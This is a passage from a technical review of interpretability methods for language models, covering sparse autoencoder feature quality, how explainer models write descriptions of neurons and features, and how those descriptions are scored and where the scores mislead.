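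### The features that carry the most activation

An average over all the features in an SAE gives a rare feature as much weight as one that is active all the time. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, argue that this hides a problem. They define a feature's dominance on an input as its share of the total activation:

$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{|f_i(x)|}{\sum_j |f_j(x)|}$$

A feature's dominance is its share of the total activation, so a feature with an activation of 6 out of a total of 20 has a dominance of 0.3. Zhang and Wang averaged each feature's dominance over many inputs, ranked the features in each of more than 600 SAEs by that average, and divided each ranking into quarters.

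They then tested the descriptions by asking a language model to rank three passages on which the feature's activation was low, medium and high. Guessing would give the right order one time in six. The model was right 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1% of the time for the rest, and it did worse on the dominant quarter in 65.2% of the SAEs.

The gap of 2.3 percentage points is small and varies with the type of SAE. It was about 5 points for TopK SAEs and absent for JumpReLU SAEs, though Zhang and Wang suspect it was absent because their JumpReLU SAEs weren't very sparse. The gap remained after changes to the explainer and the judge, and in comparisons between features that were active equally often. It also appeared in synthetic SAEs with known concepts, which didn't require a language model as a judge. We therefore can't assume that the dominant features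 are the best understood.

Dominant features were also more redundant. Zhang and Wang counted two features as redundant if their decoder vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the median SAE, features in the top quarter had 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average active feature.

Some of these pairs write nearly the same thing into the model but respond to different contexts. Zhang and Wang call this sharding. In an SAE for Pythia-160M, one feature is active on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose", but their decoder vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.74. In the test text, the first was active 316 times and the second 57 times, but only 7 of those times were together. When the researchers added each feature's direction to prompts where neither was active, both raised the logit of the same word, "aim", by about 0.6 on average. Someone who labeled these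 features by their inputs alone would think they were unrelated.

This matters for circuits because dominant features tend to have heavy edges in an attribution graph. But a feature can be very active and have little effect on the answer, and Zhang and Wang's measure of dominance doesn't account for that effect.

### Are imperfect features still useful?

Most of the researchers who found these faults still think features are worth using. Leask and colleagues recommend trying SAEs of several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. Paulo and Belrose see an SAE as a useful way in practice to divide up the activations, and reject only the claim that it lists the features the model truly uses. Bricken and colleagues think a small SAE gives a summary that a larger one can refine, so getting the number of features right matters less than one might think. In the base64 case, for example,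 they noticed the puzzling third feature because they already knew from the smaller SAE what the group had in common.

Some of the faults also have partial remedies. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from many SAEs and used those that recurred most often to initialise a new one. After brief further training, the new SAE reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable features. Grouping related features into one supernode, as Lindsey and colleagues did with their "Texas" features, reduces the damage from splitting and sharding, but a researcher has to recognise that the features belong together.

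Chanin and colleagues are more worried. They accept that separate features for upper-case and lower-case L may be no worse than a single feature, and sometimes better. Absorption concerns them because the exceptions look arbitrary and a feature's examples don't reveal them. They think it could make features unreliable for detecting deception or bias, where missing a case may be harmful, and could make circuits much larger than expected. Changing an SAE's size or sparsity did not eliminate it.

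Absorption only weakens inferences from a feature being inactive. When the "starts with S" feature is active, the word very probably starts with S, but the word may also start with S when the feature is inactive. Similarly, a labelled node in a circuit is better evidence that the model represents a concept than a missing node is that it doesn't.

Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, observe that researchers have not agreed on how to define or measure monosemanticity. The studies above use measures that could rank the same features differently: Jermyn's ratings, the overlap between lists of 80 units and the ordering of three passages. Most of the large comparisons also depend on descriptions written by a language model, so a low score may mean that the feature has several meanings or only that the description was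 poor.

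## How does a language model write a description of a node?

A language model, called the explainer, writes most descriptions of neurons and features without access to the inside of the network it is describing. It reads passages in which the node was active, with the active tokens marked, and writes a phrase that says what those tokens have in common. The phrase describes only the inputs that activate the node, unless researchers also give the explainer information about the node's outputs.

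This method works for any node with a single activation per token, such as a neuron or a feature. An attention head outputs a vector at each token, so researchers have to break that output into features before they can use the method.

### From examples to a label

In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) labelled 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the research lab Transluce. One of these was neuron 8883 in layer 31. They first ran the model on a million chat conversations and about 10 billion tokens of web text, and recorded each neuron's activation at every token. They split this text into three equal parts so they could write descriptions from one and test them on another.

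For each neuron, the passages with the highest activations were kept. Those for neuron 8883 include a shareholder notice in capital letters, a Russian answer about datasets, a page from a bug tracker and an Italian sentence about black holes.

The next step is to mark the active tokens. Early work listed every token with an activation from 0 to 10, which breaks up the text. Choi and colleagues instead put double braces around the most active tokens and left the rest of the passage unchanged, which led to better descriptions. Other pipelines combine the two methods. Delphi, a software library from the research group EleutherAI, marks the phrase "over the moon" in one of its sample passages and lists the activation strengths 5, 6 and 9 after the passage.

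The explainer then receives instructions, a worked example and 10 to 20 marked passages. Its answer is typically 10 to 20 tokens long, according to *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). Delphi's prompt includes an instruction not to list several possible interpretations. This keeps labels readable, but it makes the explainer more likely to give one phrase even when a node responds to unrelated things.

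An explainer can give very different answers on different attempts. These are five candidates for neuron 8883, slightly shortened:

| Candidate description | Score |
|---|---|
| Specific delimited terms, particularly technical words | 0.04 |
| Tokens with certain capital letters, especially "A" and "B" | 0.28 |
| Word fragments such as "ab", "stab", "LAB", "CAB" and "НАБ" | 0.86 |
| Terms related to technical information or official documents | 0.01 |
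| Mentions of stability, reliability or quality | 0.08 |

The score is the correlation between the neuron's real activations and those that a simulator predicts from the description. The third candidate is clearly the best, because all four passages contain the letters "ab" or their Cyrillic equivalent, in "ABLE", "наборов", "NOTABUG" and "stabilito". Two of the weaker candidates describe what the passages are about, and the last seems to be based on misreading a fragment of spelling as a meaning. The pipeline keeps the highest-scoring candidate, so only one attempt has to produce a good description.

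### From GPT-2 neurons to SAE features

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI introduced this way of describing neurons at scale in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They used GPT-4 as both explainer and simulator, and described all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. The average score was 0.151, and OpenAI said the vast majority of the descriptions scored poorly. Just over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, had a description that scored at least 0.8, and OpenAI found most of these neurons not very interesting.

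The low scores are partly due to the neurons themselves. If a neuron is highly polysemantic, or represents something people have no word for, no short phrase will describe it well. But the explainer also affects the scores. Larger explainers wrote better descriptions, and even GPT-4's were worse than those written by people. Scores also rose when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its description based on the neuron's responses to them.

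Choi and colleagues focused on improving the explainer and the simulator. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, write 50 candidate descriptions for each of 2,000 neurons, and then fine-tuned it on the best ones. The fine-tuned explainer needed 50 candidates to reach the same score that the original reached with 150. They also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the simulator, which made it practical to score 25 candidates for every description in the final database.

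Neurons in this model can have negative as well as positive activations, so each neuron in the database has one description for each sign. The two can be related, as in a neuron that activates most negatively on places in the Pacific Northwest and most positively on phrases such as "east coast".

For comparison, one of the researchers described 100 neurons by hand and could check the score while revising. On new passages, the human descriptions averaged 0.55 and the automated ones 0.61. The simulator had learned from descriptions much like the explainer's, so the team repeated the test with a simulator without that training. The human average was then 0.34 and the automated average 0.38. The comparison still favours the explainer somewhat, since it had 25 attempts at each neuron and the human made about three.

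*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* applies the same approach to SAE features, using a pipeline called Delphi. The pipeline collected activations over 10 million tokens and showed the explainer, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, 40 passages of 32 tokens for each feature. A language model then tested each description by using it to judge which passages activate the feature (detection) and whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate it (fuzzing). Showing the explainer 40 passages instead of 10 raised median accuracy by about three percentage points on both tests, and showing it 60 brought no further gain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did no better than Llama as the explainer, and both did about as well as a person. This set-up probably can't describe features that depend on more than 32 tokens of context.

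The basic method has changed little since. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) uses Gemini 3 Flash as the explainer, but still gives it 32-token passages with marked spans and activations from 0 to 10. Some recent work changes how the explainer learns. *SAEExplainer* (2026) argues that the usual explainers get no feedback on their descriptions, which are often too general or wrong. It uses the features' activations to guide the explainer's training. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) turns a feature's decoder vector directly into a description, without example passages.

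### How the choice of examples shapes the label

Choi and colleagues showed their explainer only the strongest activations. Bricken and colleagues had earlier included examples from a feature's whole range of activations, and Delphi can do either. The choice can change the label a lot. For one Gemma 2 9B feature, the top examples led to a description of buffers as things that separate or protect, which had a detection accuracy of 74%. Examples from the whole range led to a broader description that also covered "buff" and the television character Buffy, and its accuracy was 93%.

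For another feature, the top examples worked better. They showed that the feature responds to text describing food, often leftovers, and the explainer's description scored 89%. When given examples from the whole range, the explainer missed this pattern and wrote about prepositions, articles and words that signal possession or quantity. That description scored 54%, barely better than guessing.

Across more than 500 features, sampling from the whole range of activations raised median accuracy by two percentage points on detection and four on fuzzing. The tests drew equally on weak and strong activations, so they were bound to penalise a description that fits only the strongest. This seems the right way to test descriptions for circuits, because a node can matter on a prompt where it is only moderately active. Choi and colleagues found neurons that strongly influenced an answer even though their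 activations were below the range the descriptions covered.

The corpus matters as well as the sampling. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) examined the sentences that most activated single coordinates of BERT, a Google language model from 2018. On questions from the website Quora, coordinate 221 was most active on questions about the meaning of songs. On sentences from Wikipedia, it was most active on historical events, mostly in sentences that began with a date. In a collection of novels, its top sentences described characters taking out objects such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. A label based on only one of these datasets would have been clear and well supported by that dataset, but misleading.

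Two annotators both found a pattern in 20 of 25 sets of the sentences that most strongly activated a single coordinate, compared with 4 of 29 sets of random sentences. But the patterns rarely carried over to other datasets, and each coordinate had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets. The top sentences for random directions showed patterns about as often as those for single coordinates, in 27 of 33 sets.

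Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to the layout of BERT's activation space. Sentences from each dataset occupy their own region, and sentences that are close together tend to be similar. The sentences furthest along any direction within one region are therefore likely to be close together and have something in common, even if the direction has no general meaning.

The units in this study were coordinates of the final layer's hidden state, which has no privileged basis, so the illusion may be weaker for MLP neurons and SAE features. Delphi's descriptions had similar average scores whichever of two corpora the examples came from. This is mildly reassuring, but the two corpora could still have given the same feature different labels. Researchers can reduce the risk by mixing different kinds of text, as Choi and colleagues did with chats and web pages.

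A corpus can also contain no text that activates a given feature, which leaves the explainer without examples. In an SAE with 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, 15% of the features were never active in Delphi's 10 million tokens of web text. With text closer to the SAE's training data, only 1% were never active.

### Descriptions based on outputs

A description of a node's inputs can be correct without explaining what the node does with them. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. It might make the model start the next word with a capital letter, or it might add one to a count of sentences. The explainer needs different evidence to describe effects like these.

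Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested two ways of providing it. The first, VocabProj, needs no text at all. It treats the node's direction *d* as if it were the final residual stream and calculates the logits that would result:

$$w = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(d)$$

Here *W_U* is the matrix that turns the residual stream into logits, and LayerNorm is the rescaling that comes just before it. The explainer reads the 50 tokens with the highest values in *w* and the 50 with the lowest, and describes what they have in common. The second method, TokenChange, uses steering. The researchers ran the model on 32 short random prompts with the node's activation set to a high value, and gave the explainer the tokens whose logits changed most on average.

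Two tests compared descriptions based on a node's outputs with the usual kind, which are based on input examples. In the input test, a language model read a description and wrote five sentences that should activate the node and five that should not. The description passed if the first five activated the node more strongly on average. In the output test, a language model used the description to try to distinguish text generated while the node was amplified from text generated while other nodes were amplified. Input-based descriptions usually did better on the input test, and output-based ones on the output test. Giving the explainer both kinds of evidence generally worked best.

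The researchers also compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 features of Gemma 2 SAEs. The descriptions were similar in 41% of cases, and the outputs pointed to a broader concept than the inputs did in 23%. The descriptions covered different aspects that made sense together in another 23%, and had no clear relation in 13%. For example, one feature is active on political events and milestones but promotes words for days, weeks and months.

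Output evidence is most useful when a node has a simple effect but complicated triggers. An explainer that describes such a node from its inputs would have to work out much of the computation leading up to it, whereas the tokens the node promotes may show an obvious pattern. The "reputation" feature from the first section is an example. Delphi's developers found that, in the same layer of Gemma 2 9B, features with poor input descriptions tended to have slightly better output descriptions.

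A feature's promoted and suppressed tokens also help when the corpus contains no examples that activate it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used these tokens to write prompts that might activate 1,850 features that had seemed dead. The prompts activated 62% of the residual stream features but only 9% of the MLP features. In most of the successful cases, the prompt was a single token after the beginning-of-text marker.

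Output evidence is of little use for some nodes. VocabProj works less well in early layers, whose outputs pass through much more computation before they reach the logits. Neither method suits a feature that represents something words don't express naturally, such as a token's position in the text.

*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature's inputs, its outputs and the connection between them. The study covered 215 Gemma 2 features that had good descriptions of both inputs and outputs. The two descriptions expressed the same concept for only 29% of the features. For 64%, the concepts were different but related, as with a feature that is active on text about tourism and promotes destinations such as Malibu and Kauai. The remaining 7% had no established connection. One of these features responds to the word "progress" and promotes British English forms such as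 "whilst" and "enquiry", so a description of only its inputs or its outputs would not help a reader predict the other.

### Agents that test their own descriptions

An ordinary explainer can use only the passages it is given, even if one more example would show which description is right. Several recent systems instead use an agent, a language model that can run experiments on the node and revise its description based on the results.

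*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) introduces an agent called InterpAgent. For each candidate description, it writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not, and runs them through the model. It ranks the candidates on seven measures, examines their failures and proposes revisions. If two quite different descriptions do about equally well, it reports both and flags the feature as polysemantic.

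The original label for one Gemma 2 feature was about knowledge and understanding of technology and troubleshooting. InterpAgent found that the text was in informal French, which the label did not mention.

To see how often revision helps, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando ranked a one-shot label against labels from four rounds of revision:

| Explainer | One-shot label ranked first | A revised label ranked first | Features |
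|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 36.6% | 63.5% | 1,600 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.8% | 79.2% | 300 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 16.7% | 83.3% | 60 |

These results look better than they are, because each one-shot label was ranked against four revised ones. If all five labels were equally good and their ranks were independent, a revised label would come first 80% of the time. The results for Gemini and Claude are close to that, and the result for GPT-4o mini is well below it. With Claude, the one-shot label came first for 10 features and the label from the last round for 14. Revised labels for the same feature often resemble one another, so their ranks may not be independent, in which case a revised label would come first by chance less than 80% of the time. Revision may therefore improve the labels, but the table can't show by how much.

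Parkhamchuk and Payne compared automated and human descriptions more directly. They first checked Delphi's descriptions of 50 Gemma 2 features by hand and judged 19 of them inadequate. Seven were too broad or too narrow, seven described the inputs of features that were mainly about outputs, two were wrong and three were hard to read. They then built an agent to fix these problems, with tools for sampling weaker activations, testing hypotheses and steering the model. Human experts described the same features using similar tools.

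On the 27 features that all three described, Delphi's descriptions averaged 83.8% across detection, fuzzing and a third test based on text similarity. The agent's averaged 81.6% and the experts' 67.6%. Delphi and the agent each scored best on 13 features, and the experts scored best on one.

The two studies' results are easier to reconcile than they first appear, because the studies measured improvement differently. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando checked whether any of four revisions ranked above the original label, and a revision can rank higher by a tiny margin. Parkhamchuk and Payne compared one final label from each method and averaged the scores, so large losses on some features could cancel out gains on others. InterpAgent also tested how well labels predicted activations on prompts that a language model had written for the test, while Delphi uses passages from ordinary text.

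Both studies also found individual labels that an agent had clearly improved. For example, Delphi had described one feature as responding to the word "on", and Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent found that it responds to nouns related to television. But their agent sometimes reached a correct description and then made it worse. It reworded one feature's description 45 times to try to gain two points, without running any more experiments.

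On average, the input descriptions from Liu and colleagues' agent scored 91.4%, against 78.3% for an earlier agent, and its output descriptions scored 66.7%, against 27.8% for TokenChange. However, the agent had up to ten rounds to revise its descriptions using the same scores, while TokenChange writes its description once. The agent's most useful addition may be a method that doesn't need a corpus. It puts each token in the vocabulary into a short template, such as "The" followed by the token, and checks which tokens activate the feature. Descriptions that started from this evidence scored 88.5% on the input test after revision.

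The human result is the most surprising, because people had done about as well as the explainer in Delphi's own comparison and only slightly worse in Transluce's. The results probably differ because people were trying to write different kinds of description. Transluce's annotator could see the score and revise to improve it, whereas Parkhamchuk and Payne's experts tried to cover edge cases, weaker activations and effects on the output. For one feature, Delphi's description was "The phrase 'so far'", which scored 97.5% on detection. The experts' description also mentioned "thus far" and "to date", and scored 59%.

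Parkhamchuk and Payne consider the experts' descriptions better and think the extra detail made the scoring model less accurate. They set the criteria for a good description themselves, so this is partly a matter of judgement, but a drop of almost 40 points after adding two related phrases suggests a problem with the test. The agent could also have used steering to identify features that mainly affect outputs, but it rarely did, because describing a feature's effects did not improve its detection or fuzzing score.

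## How are descriptions scored, and what do the scores miss?

Researchers score a description by giving it to a language model, the judge, and checking whether the judge can use it to predict something about the node. The tests differ in what the judge predicts and in the text used. The choice of text can affect a score as much as the quality of the description does.

### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

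Bills and colleagues introduced simulation, the oldest of these scores, along with their neuron descriptions. A simulator reads a description and a passage, then predicts the node's activation at every token. The score is the correlation between the predictions *p_i* and the real activations *a_i*:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)(p_i - \bar p)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (p_i - \bar p)^2}}$$

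A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the activations, and 0 means the two have no linear relationship. Predicting every token takes a lot of compute, so researchers usually test only a few passages, some that activate the node very strongly and some chosen at random.

SAE features are inactive on almost every token, so simulating one mostly means identifying the active tokens. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* therefore uses yes-or-no questions, which need less compute. In detection, the judge reads whole passages and decides which ones activate the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the judge decides whether those tokens activate the feature. If a feature responds to the American football position "tight end", the judge should accept a passage with "tight end" marked and reject one with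 "about" marked.

Both scores are the share of correct answers. The researchers used 100 passages that activate the feature, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 random passages that do not. Guessing would score about 50%. They also tried a surprisal score, which measures whether the description makes the activating passages easier for a language model to predict, and an embedding score, which measures whether those passages are similar in meaning to the description.

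### Intervention scores

All of these scores test input claims. Intervention scoring tests an output claim, by checking whether the description fits text that the model writes while the feature is amplified. The model continues a set of prompts with and without the intervention, and the judge reads the results. If *z* is the description and *p* the probability that the judge gives it, the score is

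$$S = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid \text{text with intervention}) - \log p(z \mid \text{normal text})\big]$$

If the intervention always makes the description 7.4 times as probable, *S* is 2.

A strong enough intervention can make any feature look interpretable, for example by making the model repeat one word. Delphi's developers therefore compare interventions that change the model's next-token probabilities by the same average amount. In layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, features from a trained SAE scored higher than features from a randomly initialised one, and real descriptions scored higher than descriptions assigned at random.

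### How well the scores agree

Delphi's developers compared the input scores on 800 descriptions of Gemma 2 9B features. They also had people rate 81 descriptions against about 700 passages on a four-point scale from "not related to the text" to "describes the activation of the tokens". The table gives rank correlations and the cost of scoring 100,000 features on 100 passages each, with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge for the first three scores.

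| Score | Correlation with human ratings | Correlation with simulation | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.69 | 0.75 | $676 |
| Simulation | 0.60 | – | $3,600 |
| Detection | 0.59 | 0.44 | $588 |
| Surprisal | 0.34 | 0.15 | – |
| Embedding | 0.32 | 0.28 | about $50 |

Fuzzing scores agreed best with people's ratings, and fuzzing cost less than a fifth as much as simulation. But the wording of the rating scale suggests that people were judging how well a description fits passages where the feature is active. If so, their ratings would be weak evidence of whether the description also fits passages where the feature is inactive.

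The same description can score high by one method and low by another. One description, of linking verbs mostly in formal or descriptive writing, scored 0.90 on fuzzing because the judge could recognise a correctly marked "is". It scored only 0.43 on detection because it is too vague about which sentences count. Another description, of web addresses that contain query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. Recognising a marked web address is easy, but the simulator had to work out which parts of the address activated the feature. The researchers recommend using more than one score for this reason.

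### The word "stop"

EleutherAI illustrates the difference between broad and narrow descriptions with a feature for the word "stop" in certain contexts. In a simplified version, the feature is active on "stop" only after "don't", but it is described as "the word 'stop'". Suppose a judge applies this description perfectly to 100 passages that activate the feature and 100 that don't.

All the activating passages contain "stop", so the judge gets them right. If one of the 100 negatives, the passages that don't activate the feature, also contains "stop", the judge makes one mistake in 200 and its accuracy is 99.5%. If all 100 negatives contain "stop" without "don't" before it, the judge gets them all wrong and its accuracy falls to 50%, no better than guessing. The feature, description and judge are the same in both cases, so the difference in score comes from the choice of negatives.

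A description that is too narrow behaves differently. Suppose half the activating passages are song lyrics and the description is "'don't stop' in song lyrics":

| Description | 1% of negatives contain "stop" | All negatives contain "stop" |
|---|---|---|
| "stop" | 99.5% | 50% |
| "stop" after "don't" | 100% | 100% |
| "don't stop" in song lyrics | 75% | 75% |

Negatives are usually chosen at random, and few of them are near misses because most features are active in less than 0.1% of text. With random negatives, the broad description looks almost perfect and the narrow one looks poor. But if only one "stop" in twenty follows "don't", someone using the broad description to predict when the feature is active would be wrong about 19 of every 20 occurrences of "stop".

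This arithmetic also helps explain why the experts' description of the "so far" feature scored so much lower than Delphi's. Few random passages contain "thus far" or "to date", so adding these phrases to the description should have lowered the score very little, even if the feature ignores both. If the negatives were random, most of the drop must have come from the judge misapplying the longer description.

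### Does simulation favour broad descriptions?

EleutherAI argues that simulation favors recall (the share of a node's activations that its description covers) over precision (the share of text fitting the description that activates the node). A simulator could mark every "stop" as activating the node and still achieve a high correlation.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives an example with six animal pictures and a neuron that is active on the three pets (two dogs and a cat). The description "animal" has perfect recall but a precision of only 0.5, while "dog" has perfect precision but a recall of 0.67. A measure based on only precision or only recall can't identify "pet" as the best description.

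They then tested 18 measures in two ways. They removed half of a correct concept's labels at random, which imitates a description that is too narrow, and they added extra labels, which imitates one that is too broad. The score from a sound measure should drop in both cases. Only five measures passed, including correlation, but correlation failed when they computed it on a mixture of top and random passages, which is how researchers normally use it for simulation.

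The "stop" example shows why the sample matters. If each passage is treated as either active or inactive and, as before, 1% of inactive passages contain "stop" and one "stop" in twenty follows "don't", the broad description's predictions have a correlation of about 0.22 with the feature's activity over a large random sample of text. In a test with five top passages and five random ones, the correlation is 1 if none of the random passages contains "stop", which happens 95% of the time.

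The bias comes from how the passages are chosen, not from correlation itself. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) recalculated its simulation scores using only random passages and got much lower values. SAE features still scored higher than the baselines, especially in early layers, so biased sampling can inflate scores without changing which method scores higher.

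Detection and fuzzing with random negatives have a similar bias. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) notes that slightly broad descriptions score well on both, while narrow ones lose points by missing activating passages.

### Descriptions that list several meanings

Zhang and Wang imagine a feature that is active on mentions of Socrates and on mentions of Los Angeles. The description "mentions of Socrates or Los Angeles" would let a judge classify every passage correctly, however hard the negatives were. The description would rightly score high, but the feature would still be polysemantic. These scores measure how well a description predicts a node's activity, not whether the node has a single meaning.

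Explainers often leave a meaning out. Delphi's prompt discourages lists, so its explainer might write only "mentions of Socrates". If half the activating passages in the test are about Los Angeles, this description scores 75%. But if passages about Los Angeles activate the feature only weakly and the test uses only the strongest activations, the description scores 100%. A description can therefore score highly whether it includes a second meaning or omits it.

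*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) treats the number of meanings a feature has as a separate question. Its method writes several descriptions of each feature and measures how similar they are. Features with less similar descriptions count as more polysemantic. This method would probably identify the Socrates feature as polysemantic. However, two of the measures the paper uses to test descriptions, AUC and the difference in average activation, are among those that failed the checks by Oikarinen and colleagues.

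A circuit label can reasonably be a list. If a prompt mentions Socrates and not Los Angeles, a reader can see which part of the description applies. But the description's high score isn't evidence that the node has only one meaning.

### Scores from untrained transformers

If a high score showed that a feature reflects something the model has learned, features from an untrained model should score badly. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this with Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on each model and on several randomised versions of it. One version had the model's weights from before training, another had all its weights replaced by random numbers, and a third kept its token vectors but had its other weights randomised.

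In a further control, the trained model received fresh random noise in place of each token's vector, so the same word had a different vector each time it appeared. Llama 3.1 70B described 100 features from each SAE and then judged the descriptions.

For the largest model, fuzzing scores for the trained and randomised versions largely overlapped, while scores for the noise control were near chance. The randomised versions of the smallest model did relatively worse. This fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that such scores could distinguish trained from random one-layer transformers.

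This is probably because random weights still give each word a consistent effect on the activations, so an SAE can find a feature for it. In a randomised version of the largest model, one feature in layer 24 was active on the word "tasks". The description "the word 'tasks'" would be correct and would deserve a high score, but that score would not be evidence that training had taught the model anything about tasks.

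Heap and colleagues found a difference between trained and randomised models that the scores had missed. For each feature, they measured the entropy of its activations over tokens, which is zero if the feature is active on only one token and rises as its activation spreads over more. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models, but in the randomised models it was generally lower and features did not become more complex with depth. The trained model also had features that were active on many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions. The researchers therefore claim only that average scores don't show SAEs finding more in trained models, not that SAEs find nothing more.

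Randomising the SAE instead of the transformer, by contrast, lowers scores sharply. Delphi's developers found that features from a randomly initialised SAE had a median detection score of 54%, compared with 74% for a trained one and 51% for random descriptions. The score therefore depends on how well an SAE picks out patterns in a model's activations, but it doesn't show whether those patterns come from the model's training or from the text.

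### Stricter tests of neuron descriptions

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested 300 of OpenAI's descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons, all with simulation scores of at least 0.8. For each description, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit it and put each into a sentence. They also collected text that activated the neuron and checked whether it fit the description.

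On average, precision was 0.64 and recall was 0.50. One neuron described as "days of the week" was inactive on "Thursday" in one sentence and active on "Philadelphia" in another. These tests are strict because they count any activation above zero as active, however weak. The new scores had a correlation of −0.1 with the old ones, although a strong correlation was unlikely because all the old scores lay between 0.8 and 1.

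The researchers also combined neurons that had similar descriptions. With a simple classifier trained on the activations of 16 such neurons, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose to 0.73. But with 16 random neurons it reached 0.69, so choosing neurons by their descriptions added little.

Huang and colleagues then tested whether the neurons had the effects their descriptions suggested. Suppose a neuron represents years and the prompt is "The year after 2023 is". If researchers replace the neuron's activation with the one it has for "The year after 2000 is", the model should answer "2001". They made swaps like this in sets of neurons whose descriptions mentioned the relevant concept. These neurons had about as much effect as random ones on most tasks, with the exception of those involving numbers.

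The test is arguably too demanding for a description of inputs, since a neuron can respond to years without passing the year on to the answer, and a concept may be spread over hundreds of neurons. But neurons with a causal role did exist, and the descriptions were a poor way to find them. The researchers also chose neurons by how well their activations matched the relevant words in the test, and these had much larger effects. In the first layer, the best-matching 20% of neurons accounted for about 80% of the effect.

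These results show that a description can have a simulation score of 0.8 and still make many mistakes, but they concern neurons and an early explainer, so they don't give an error rate for current descriptions of SAE features. Part of the problem is vague wording. More than 30% of OpenAI's descriptions contain "related to", and it is unclear whether "pizza and related food items" includes pasta. *Semantic Regexes* tries to avoid this by writing descriptions in a structured language.

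### Harder negatives and generated text

The most direct way to find overly broad descriptions is to test them on negatives that resemble the activating passages. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) selects up to 50 passages in which the feature is inactive but another feature with a similar decoder vector is active, and scores these separately from 50 random negatives. Two language models each write descriptions and judge the other's.

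Decoder similarity may not always find the closest cases, because it compares what features write into the model, not the text that activates them. The sharded features in an earlier section wrote nearly the same thing while responding to different words, "the" and "whose". For the "stop" feature, it would be simpler to choose passages that contain "stop" but don't activate the feature. EleutherAI suggests a related test, which replaces the active word with a synonym that doesn't activate the feature. Testing only on near misses would understate how useful a description is on ordinary text, so it makes sense to report scores for both.

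Another way to test precision is to have a language model write text that fits the description, and then run that text through the model being studied. Given the description "the word 'stop'", the language model would write many sentences without "don't", and the feature would be inactive on them. *SAEExplainer* gives two real examples. Neuronpedia's label for one feature was about instructions for web development, but text written from that label didn't activate the feature, which responds to the programming language Dart. Another feature's label was about third-person singular verbs, but the feature responds to "Hates" in film titles.

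Scoring a description on text generated from it has the opposite weakness to using random negatives, because a description that is too narrow can score well. All the generated text may activate the feature even if the description misses many other passages that activate it. *Circuit Insights* (2025) uses a framework called FADE, which compares activations on generated text with those on ordinary text. One of its metrics, purity, measures whether the feature also activates on text that the description doesn't cover.

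Most of these tests ignore how strong an activation is. Zhang and Wang created 80 synthetic features and wrote two descriptions of each, a correct one and one that swapped the inputs that cause high activations with those that cause middling ones. Both descriptions were right about when the feature was active. Their test, in which a judge ranks three passages by activation, scored the correct description higher for all 80 features. No test based on yes-or-no questions did so for more than 22. Confusing high and middling activations could matter in an attribution graph, where a feature's activation multiplies the weight of every edge leaving it.

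### Scoring without a written description

In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) left out descriptions so that they could measure a feature's quality separately from the quality of its description. Their judge sees five passages, four that activate the feature and one intruder that doesn't, and has to pick the intruder. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

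The researchers tried this themselves on 56 SAE features from SmolLM2 135M, a very small language model. They were right 65% of the time on average, and 78% of the time with the strongest activations. A third of the features scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with theirs. That is higher than the 0.69 for fuzzing, but people and models were doing the same task here, unlike in the fuzzing comparison.

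This method partly addresses the objection about lists. If the Socrates feature responds to its two meanings equally often, the four activating passages will include both meanings in seven tests out of eight. The judge has no description to explain why those passages belong together, so the intruder is harder to find. But the method doesn't fix the problem of easy negatives. Anyone could spot an unrelated passage among four that contain "don't stop", even without noticing that "don't" was necessary.

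*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) tested whether a feature is active on new text that resembles passages that activate it. For each feature, GPT-4.1-mini read 15 activating passages and wrote ten similar ones. Of 1,347 Gemma 2 2B features with description scores of at least 0.9, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new passages, including 23 that were active on a fifth or fewer.

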